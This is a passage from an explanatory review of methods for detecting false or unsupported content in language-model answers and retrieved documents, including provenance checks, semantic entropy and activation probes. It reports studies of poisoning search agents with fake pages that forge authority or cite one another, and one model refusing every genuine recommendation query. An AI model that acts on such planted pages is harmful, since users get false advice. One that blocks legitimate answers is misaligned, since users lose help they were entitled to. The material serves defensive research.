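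The paper also reports no results for true documents. A model that rejected every document that came with a warning would score a perfect 0%, so the low figures could partly reflect general caution. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of false records given to Claude Opus 5, calls for the missing test, which would measure whether a provenance policy reduces the use of unsupported records while preserving the correct use of supported ones.

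In all 19 models, the warning about the source worked better than the sentence refuting the document. This is useful when the source deserves the warning, but a model that gives more weight to a source's reputation than to evidence about the claim would probably also reject a correct statement from a disreputable source.

Models make much poorer use of a source's name without a warning. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was the true one multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so some of the errors were doublings, like 8 g for 4 g. Models should change their answers more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one, but they did so at a rate near chance. A site's popularity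 affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models did no better. Several simple instructions improved the results, including asking the model to rate the site's reliability before it answered again.

A model can misuse a source's answer even when the prompt states how reliable the source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor had chosen, say, option D. The prompt also gave the probability *p* that the predictor was right, and said that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the prediction should multiply the odds of D, relative to any other option, by 3*p* / (1 − *p*). This factor is 1 at *p* = 25%, so the prediction carries no information, and 0 at *p* = 0, so D must be wrong. In both cases, both models still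 moved substantially towards the predicted option.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in Schlichtkrull's experiment, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The closest tests on newer models measure whether a false claim reaches the final answer when the agent has also seen genuine search results, so their rates aren't directly comparable with his.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put pages promoting a fake product or service among real search results on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Across 13 models, agents recommended the fake in an average of 13.4% of attacked cases, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The successful attacks mostly imitated good provenance. A single page with forged institutional authority succeeded in 14.2% of cases, several seemingly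 independent pages that agreed in 24.8%, and pages that combined false authority with citations of one another in 37.2%. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average.

Research agents did worse. When Zhu and colleagues put one false document among the search results, the agents adopted its conclusion in 54.7% of reports, compared with 0% without it. The researchers used only documents that five models, including the three that powered the agents, had identified as misleading when asked to check them. The agents' models could therefore detect the falsehood when checking was their only task, but they often failed to do so while writing a report.

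Telling agents to be sceptical helps somewhat. A prompt telling them to examine and compare sources reduced the success rate on three of Chen and colleagues' models, from 31.4% to 24.6%, from 20.1% to 12.9% and from 17.4% to 6.1%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models were too suspicious of genuine content, which Schlichtkrull's test couldn't show. They asked for recommendations of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in ten scenarios. When all the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers added pages promoting an invented skill, Claude still refused every time and GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill every time. Claude's perfect record under attack therefore came with a very high false positive rate, at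 least for this kind of question.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of distinct pages making the false claim from one to two to three, the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% to 55% to 77%, while repeating one page made little difference. Provenance can show which reports are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a filter that groups news reports by who copied whom and gives the judging model only one report from each group. When the attack consisted of copied reports, the filter cut the false share of claims accepted by the model phi4 from 27% to 6%. The filter did nothing against sources that colluded, because they hadn't copied one another.

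### What a provenance record can establish

Suppose the company that installed the medicines file had a complete record for it. The record would establish the file's origin by identifying the account that uploaded it. A digital signature, which publishers can also attach to model files, would establish the file's integrity by showing that nobody had altered it since the publisher signed it. The edit history would show who entered 8 g and when, so that person could be held accountable for the error.

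A valid signature doesn't show that the 8 g dose is right, because the publisher may have signed the file with the error in it. Correcting the dose to 4 g without signing the file again would invalidate the signature, even though the sentence would then be true.

The record of a statement's origin can also be wrong. Karunanidhi assumes that attackers can't change an entry's trust label, but cites an argument by Yedidel Louck that they sometimes can. For example, an agent might summarise an untrusted web page and store the summary as its own note. A false statement from the page would then carry a trusted label unless the system had permanently attached the original source when the text arrived.

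Source credibility is still useful for deciding where to look for errors. If one in five claims in anonymous uploads is false, and one in fifty in a national drug reference, a pharmacist with time to check 100 claims would expect to find 20 errors by checking the uploads or 2 by checking the reference. But every claim in a file gets the same source score, so the pharmacist can use the score to choose a file to check, but not to find which dose in it is wrong.

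## Measuring how uncertain the model is

Unlike source scores, uncertainty methods assess one answer at a time, using the model that produced it. They assume that a model will keep giving the same answer if it learned the fact in training, and will otherwise make guesses that vary. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, one common explanation for the guessing is that training rewards fluent answers more than declining to answer.

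*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. In the paper's example, a model was asked repeatedly, with the same prompt, which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

The assumption doesn't cover a model that learned something false and repeats it reliably. That is the main weakness of these methods.

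### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. The simplest detector averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the N tokens it picked:

score = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

A higher score means a less expected answer. Many papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to this score and ranks answers in the same order.

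Suppose the model answers "8 g" when asked for the daily limit of paracetamol, with a probability of 0.30 for "8" and 0.95 for "g". The score, which is the average negative log probability per token, is (1.20 + 0.05) / 2, or about 0.63. If the model writes a ten-token sentence with 0.30 for "8" and 0.95 for each of the other nine tokens, the score falls to 0.17. The model is just as unsure of the dose, but the predictable tokens lower the average. Wording can also raise the score of a correct answer, because a model that always means 4 g may divide its probability between "4 g" and "eight 500 mg tablets".

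Test results vary a great deal. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.53 for perplexity on trivia questions answered by Qwen3-14B, barely better than chance, and 0.61 on biomedical questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, reports an average of 0.76 across eight question-answering datasets with Llama 3.1 8B.

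### Asking the model about its own answer

Another option is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. In the P(True) method, the prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and the options "True" and "False". The detector uses the probability that the model assigns to "True", regardless of which word the model would write. A simpler version, which works through any chat interface, asks the model to state its confidence.

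Reading the probability usually works better than asking the model to state its confidence. With Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.77 for self-evaluation by probability and 0.62 for stated confidence. But the probability method isn't reliable across datasets. With Qwen3-14B, Yao and colleagues measured 0.78 on trivia, where perplexity had almost failed, and only 0.58 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

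Self-evaluation also relies on the same training as the answer. If a model learned that the limit is 8 g, it will probably assign a high probability to "True" when it evaluates that answer.

### Semantic entropy

Instead of asking for a judgement, a detector can ask the original question several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy measures how widely those answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

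1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ. The researchers used ten.
2. Group the answers that entail each other. A language model checks whether answer A implies answer B and B implies A, given the question. "4 g" and "eight 500 mg tablets" belong together, while "4 g" and "8 g" don't.
3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group and compute H = −Σ *p* ln *p* over the groups.

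The main version estimates *p* from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well in the reported tests.

Suppose ten answers about paracetamol include six of 4 g, three of 6 g and one of 8 g. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30.

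If all ten answers are 8 g, there is one group with *p* = 1, so H = 0. Ten correct answers of 4 g also give H = 0, so the detector can't distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently correct ones.

H is a property of the question rather than of any one answer. If the six answers had been 8 g and the single one 4 g, H would still be 0.90. A detector with a threshold below 0.90 would flag the question in both cases, even though the most common answer is right in one of them.

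The grouping step can also go wrong by separating answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The year doesn't imply the day, so the detector put the answers in separate groups and reported a confabulation. The same false alarm could occur if only some answers about a dose add a caution for light adults.

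Longer answers need extra steps, because two paragraphs can differ in many details and still agree on the facts. For short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then averaged the entropy across each claim's questions.

The main experiment used six open models from 2023 and five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed on exact wording. These results made semantic entropy a standard baseline for later work.

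Farquhar and colleagues warned that the method does not guarantee factual answers, because it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Some advice to practitioners is less careful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for clinicians, describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree and calls the method readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right on average, but such a gate would pass a wrong answer, such as 8 g, if the model gave it in all ten samples.

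### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy has done less well in recent comparisons. The table gives average AUROC on the eight question-answering datasets that Li and colleagues used. Like semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT samples several answers, but it measures whether they contradict the main one.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
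| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

*BEACON* (2026), which combines 31 features in one detector, gives a similar figure of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark.

Part of the drop from 0.790 probably comes from differences in the tests. Li and colleagues sampled five answers rather than ten, and their datasets include multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. These differences can't explain the whole drop, because SelfCheckGPT scored higher using the same five samples. The way *p* is estimated can also matter. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B on SQuAD and reported a score of 0.48 when *p* was estimated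 from token probabilities and 0.67 when it was estimated from counts.

Sampling may work better on medical questions than on trivia. Yao and colleagues tested a method related to semantic entropy that groups ten answers by similarity. With Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.81 on the biomedical set and 0.66 on trivia.

These are all fairly small open models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares detectors on the commercial models GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. A variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.468 on financial summaries by GPT-4.1-mini and 0.750 on those by GPT-5.4. According to the paper, greater capability may not be the cause, since the pattern wasn't uniform across datasets. A company would therefore have to retest a detector on its own kind of question each time it changed models.

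Sampling five or ten extra answers also takes several times as much computation as generating one. Li and colleagues found that methods reusing the probabilities from a single answer need much less computation and sometimes perform as well.

### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters when ten answers are identical and wrong. They took each model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable token, and then sampled 15 more with moderate randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They counted any other wrong answer as inconsistent.

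This definition is strict because it requires all 15 samples to match. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 will match in only 46% of cases (0.95¹⁵), so some errors that the model repeats almost every time are classed as inconsistent.

Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA) became much rarer as model size increased. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. As an invented example, if a small model made 400 errors and a larger one made 200, with 100 self-consistent errors each, the share that sampling can't reveal would double from 25% to 50%. The models date from 2024, and the trend may not continue unchanged in current ones.

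Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on two sets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. A language model labelled the answers, and its labels differed from a human's in 1 of 300 cases. The AUROC figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
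|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among the training-free methods, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 probably arise because some correct answers vary between samples while self-consistent errors, by definition, hardly vary, which makes the correct answers look more suspect than the wrong ones.

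This failure follows almost directly from how the researchers chose the errors. The declines in the other rows are more informative because the definition of those errors did not require token probability or P(True) to fail. They suggest that a model's outputs contain little information about an error it has learned well.

*From Tokens to Semantics* supports this with newer models. Token probability was often still useful when the sampled answers agreed, but both signals could fail when the model repeatedly gave the same false answer with high token probabilities.

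Confident errors can also develop within a single long answer. A model that has just written "8 g" when the daily limit is 4 g may add that this equals sixteen 500 mg tablets a day. The arithmetic is right, but sixteen tablets is still twice the limit. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared false claims that began a run of errors with false claims that directly followed another. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the claims that followed another false claim, and these were nearly four times as numerous. This is a single-author preprint on small models, but it gives a reason not to be reassured by low entropy late in an answer.

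### Adding a second model

Two models are less likely to have learned the same mistake than one model is to repeat its own. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This result covers one pair of models on general questions, and overlap may be higher where many documents repeat the same mistake.

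They used this by passing the question and the first model's answer through a second model and training another probe on its activations. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ) × first probe + λ × second probe,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they chose on separate validation data. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every combination they tested. With probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which is closer to real use, the score for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

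Some of the gain comes from using a better model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and the two combined scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also improved the result, to 0.836 and 0.845, which a difference in size can't explain.

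### Gradient sensitivity

Liew and colleagues look for a sign of persistent errors in the answering model itself. They propose that a model learns a true fact from many different contexts, so many of its weights support the answer and small changes have little effect on it. The model may learn a false answer from a few odd examples, and that answer then depends on a precise combination of weights. The false answer should therefore be more sensitive to small changes, even though the model can be equally confident in both.

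The method first takes the model's answer and picks out the key name in it, ignoring filler words. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's prediction of that name. Next it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. If *g* is the first gradient and *g′* the second, the score is

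S = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g′*)),

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient and the cosine is 1 when both point in the same direction. For example, a gradient of length 2 that barely turns (cosine 0.95) gives 0.1, while one of length 6 that turns sharply (cosine 0.4) gives 3.6.

To test the method on errors that a model repeats, the researchers kept only questions on which five sampled answers largely agreed. With Llama 3 8B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.78 on SQuAD, against 0.66 for the next best method. Its lead was smaller on TriviaQA (0.72 against 0.69) and almost zero on Google search questions (0.77 against 0.76). Across three models, it scored 0.66 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while semantic entropy scored 0.42 to 0.55.

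The results depend on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. In the general test, which includes all kinds of error, the new method came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when they labelled answers by similarity of meaning to the reference, but in 6 when they labelled them by shared words. The references aren't perfect either. One of the paper's examples of a high-scoring answer is "GED", given to a question about the certificate people earn after high school. The dataset's "correct" answer is an elementary school certificate.

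The method took 263 to 294 seconds on TriviaQA, a little over twice the 113 to 123 seconds taken by methods that need no gradients. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights, so the method can't be used on models available only through a company's interface.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may flag rare facts, since a model may have memorised those from few examples too. The correct dose of a seldom-used drug could therefore look like an error. The method may also miss outdated facts, which could be a worse problem for specialist content. An old tax threshold, for example, was once correct and still appears in thousands of documents, so by the researchers' reasoning a model should hold it as robustly as a current fact. A dose such as "8 g" isn't a name, so the company would probably need the variant in which a language model picks out the key words.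 With Llama 3 8B, that variant scored 2 to 4 points lower.

### Text that the model did not write

The pharmacist, not a model, typed 8 g into the medicines file, so the company has no token probabilities for the sentence and cannot sample repeated answers. It could run a model over the sentence, but that would measure the model's uncertainty about the text rather than the pharmacist's. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about using one model to score another's answer. A low probability might reflect a wrong dose, an unfamiliar drug name or clumsy wording.

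The company could also turn the sentence into a question and put it to a model without access to the file. If all ten answers are 4 g, their conflict with the file's 8 g is a good reason to check the file. That evidence comes from what the model learned about paracetamol. If the answers vary instead, as they might for a rarely prescribed drug, the model probably lacks the fact, and the file could be right or wrong.

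The check is less reliable when the file is in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with their datasets because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. Those passages helped the models answer correctly, but a faulty passage can make the answers just as uniform. Suppose that without the medicines file, the health assistant's ten answers split six, three and one, as in the earlier example, for an entropy of 0.90. With the file in the prompt, the assistant may well give the wrong dose, 8 g, every time. The entropy would then fall to 0, and the check would miss an error on a question it would have flagged before the company installed the file.

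## Reading the model's internal activations

Sampling can't reveal a wrong dose that a model repeats every time, but the activations that produce it may still differ from those that produce a correct dose. A probe, like those Tan and colleagues tested on self-consistent errors, is meant to detect that difference.

### From an activation to a score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. A linear probe turns one such list, the activation *h*, into an estimated probability that the statement is false:

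p = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and *b* is a constant. Suppose the lists held only three numbers, with *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and *b* = −0.5. Then *w*·*h* = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and p = sigmoid(1.1 − 0.5) = sigmoid(0.6), or about 0.65.

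To train the probe, a developer collects statements labelled true or false, runs each one through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. A fitting procedure then adjusts *w* and *b*, without changing the model, until *p* is high for the false statements and low for the true ones.

A probe's result depends on which token it reads. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that signals about truth concentrate in the tokens of the exact answer. If a user asks about paracetamol and the model replies "8 g", that token is "8". But in the medicines file, the dose comes before the drug's name. The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "8" can't reflect which drug the sentence is about. The probe should therefore read a later token.

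A probe adds almost no delay because the model computes the activations anyway. For Llama 3.1 8B, the extra work is 4,096 multiplications and a sum, compared with billions of operations for each token generated. But the developer needs access to the activations, which usually means running the model on their own hardware, because commercial interfaces generally return only text and sometimes token probabilities.

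### Flagging invented entities in long answers

Most early probes checked short answers with one fact each. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag errors in long answers while the model was still writing. They labelled entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than whole claims, because it is clear which tokens make up an entity.

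The researchers had models answer thousands of prompts about specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so a real entity that the search couldn't confirm became a training example of a false one.

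An entity can be wrong in only one of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie only in the last digits. The training loss therefore combines two penalties:

- A token penalty compares every token's score with its label. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the rest, which are far more numerous.
- An entity penalty looks only at the highest score within each entity. One high-scoring token is enough for a false entity, while every token in a supported entity must score low.

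Training starts with the token penalty and gradually shifts to the entity penalty. The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to the model. LoRA can change what the model writes, so they added another penalty to limit the change.

The table gives each probe's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and the share of false entities the probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. HealthBench is a set of medical questions that the researchers left out of training.

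| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 95% |

On long answers, the probes found roughly two thirds of the false entities. In a medical answer with 100 entities, ten of them false, a probe at this setting would flag about seven false entities and nine true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for deployment. They also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On short factual questions, a threshold that meaningfully reduced hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

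The automatic labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with them for 84% of 50 sampled entities. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeller found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates held for 1,000 entities of which 100 were false, the labeller would flag about 81 false entities and 142 true ones, so only 36% of its flags would be correct. The proportion would be higher in text with more errors. The same labeller produced the reference labels for the long-answer tests, so an AUROC of 0.90 there measures agreement with the labeller and only indirectly with the facts.

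A more complex classifier doesn't seem to help much at a practical threshold. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the same kind of labels with Qwen2.5-7B but replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate only from 69% to 70%. These results need checking because the paper's accuracy column repeats the AUROC figures to four decimal places, which looks like a mistake.

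Entity labels also fit some errors poorly. Paracetamol is a real drug and 8 g is a real quantity, so the error is in the relation between them. Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as their main limitation, though their labeller sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute the error to one entity.

### Why another study reports 0.997

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on the HaluEval-QA dataset for probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The dataset supplied a correct and a wrong answer to each question, and the models read each one rather than writing their own. The prompt also contained a passage with the relevant evidence.

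This changes what the probe can learn. A model's activations may show signs of guessing when it writes its own answer. But when it reads a supplied answer next to the evidence, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the two match, which is closer to reading comprehension. The probe may also detect differences in wording between the dataset's right and wrong answers, and the paper has no wording-only comparison to rule this out. On TruthfulQA, where the model had no evidence passage, the probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925.

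The perfect 1.000 that some probes reached on a synthetic dataset is more simply explained by overlap between the training and test facts. Aiersilan built the dataset's 400 items from only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so almost every fact in the test portion must also have appeared in training.

Methods based on repeated sampling scored near chance in this study, between 0.425 and 0.541. This was almost inevitable because they sample new answers from the question alone and don't use the supplied answer, so a correct and a wrong answer to the same question get about the same score. Aiersilan attributes the result to the test design, so it isn't evidence that probes are better than sampling.

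Reading supplied answers resembles one real task, checking the medicines file, where the model also reads the sentences it is judging. But the file doesn't come with a passage of reliable evidence, and far fewer than half of its statements are probably false.

Probes do less well on specialist answers that the model wrote itself. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested Qwen3 models on MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions. Linear probes scored 0.51 on the smallest model, 0.70 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.74 on the 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a few trainable vectors to the input raised the last score to 0.84. When the researchers trained probes on two of their three datasets, which covered trivia, maths and medicine, and tested them on the third, the linear probes scored only 0.51 to 0.57. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues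 (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found that results from artificial true-false sentences held only partly, and that generalising to model-written answers remained difficult.

### Results by field and type of error

Some methods compute a fixed geometric quantity from the activations instead of training a probe. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues compared three of them in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025). The hidden score measures the volume spanned by the activations of all the tokens in a text. Matrix entropy measures how evenly those activations spread across directions. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from other tokens, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

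The researchers wrote questions with numerical answers about multiplication, historical dates and how often a word appears in a list. They added an error to some of the answers and ran the text through Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROC for the largest errors, using the best layer in each case.

| Measure | Multiplication | Dates | Word counts | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
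| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Pooling fields makes detection less accurate because each field has its own typical range of scores. A correct date can score higher than a wrong product, so no single threshold works for both.

The type of error matters even more. On the pooled questions, the hidden score reached 0.94 for answers to the wrong question. It reached only 0.03 for incoherent answers, which repeated themselves with conflicting numbers, so it ranked nearly all of them as less suspect than a normal answer. Matrix entropy reached 1.00 on the incoherent answers.

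Yeats and colleagues largely removed the difference between fields by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They changed the number by 1, 2 and 5 in each direction, computed the measure for all six copies, and expressed the original's value as

f* = (f − μ) / σ,

where f is the original's value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the copies. On the pooled questions with the smallest errors, the hidden score's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The alterations have to suit the field, though. For a dose of 8 g, these steps give 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 g, which leaves out the correct 4 g. The evidence also comes from one fairly small model and very simple sentences.

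Trained probes can be just as specialised. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), Chen, Quan and colleagues asked language models for academic references and checked the authors, title, venue, year and digital identifier separately. On Qwen2.5-32B, a probe trained on one of these items detected errors in that item with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A company that trained a probe on invented drug names could not assume that it would also detect wrong doses.

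### Using a second model as an observer

A company that uses a closed model can have an open model read the finished answer and probe the open model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on text written by other models. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest detector model typically worked best on trivia answers, whichever model had written them.

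In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a detector for unsupported content. An observer model reads the retrieved passages, the question and the response, but generates no text. The detector averages the observer's activations over the response tokens at a middle layer and applies a linear probe to the result. The researchers trained it on 15,090 responses in which people had marked unsupported content, and tested it on 2,700 others.

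The probe scored 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and took 60 milliseconds per response on a data-centre GPU. Using a 14-billion-parameter observer raised the score to 0.894 and the time to 198 milliseconds. When the researchers asked the same observers directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. They used one untuned prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

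The pooled figures somewhat overstate how well the probes detect unsupported content, because some of the models that wrote the responses made far more errors than others. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a probe gains some accuracy just by telling the two models' writing apart. On GPT-4's responses alone, the largest observer's AUROC was 0.811. All the responses came from models released in 2023, and Rathmayr and colleagues make no claim about medicine, law or finance.

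This probe also tests support rather than truth, so it should pass "8 g" if the retrieved passage is the faulty medicines file.

### Truth, familiarity or recall

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe detects. Some argue that models represent truth itself in a form that carries over across subjects. Others argue that probes mostly detect whether the content is familiar or whether the model recalled something it had learned. The answer affects which errors a probe will miss.

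Evidence that probes detect truth comes from testing them on subjects unrelated to their training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements comparing two numbers and tested them on Spanish-English translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier that saw only the wording. The classifier's accuracy was 0.49, while the probes reached 0.97 on both a 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so shared vocabulary can't explain their success.

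In the same comparison, probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements had an accuracy of 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the probe got almost every answer backwards, presumably because it had learned something about the order or size of the numbers that correlated with truth in training and with falsehood in the test.

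Even a general truth signal may not match the facts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that models develop a truth dimension that doesn't depend on wording, but only slowly, after enough training. It describes this "truth" as consistency with most of the training examples. A probe could therefore miss an outdated tax threshold, just as the gradient method could.

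Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal activations reflect recall. They had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about people, places and other subjects, then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is a typical example, since his name and Chicago often occur together. They called the other wrong answers, which were closer to pure guesses, unassociated.

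A probe at the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling learned material. The gap is partly due to how they selected the errors, because they chose associated errors that depend strongly on the subject, as correct answers also do. Still, 0.69 is above chance, so the activations contain some further information about correctness.

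Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors in the experiment, but they were concentrated among well-known subjects. For roughly the most popular third of subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular, the figures were 1% and 94%. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found a related division. Signals about truth depended mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when a model had the relevant knowledge, and more on patterns in the answer itself when it didn't.

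The evidence that truth probes respond to familiarity is less direct. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often probes retracted a verdict when the researchers introduced familiar fictional statements or unfamiliar made-up ones. The retraction rate was almost always below 10%, but on medical indications and word definitions, the made-up statements often caused more instability than the fictional ones. This suggests that familiarity affects a probe, but not that the probe detects only familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) goes further, arguing that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

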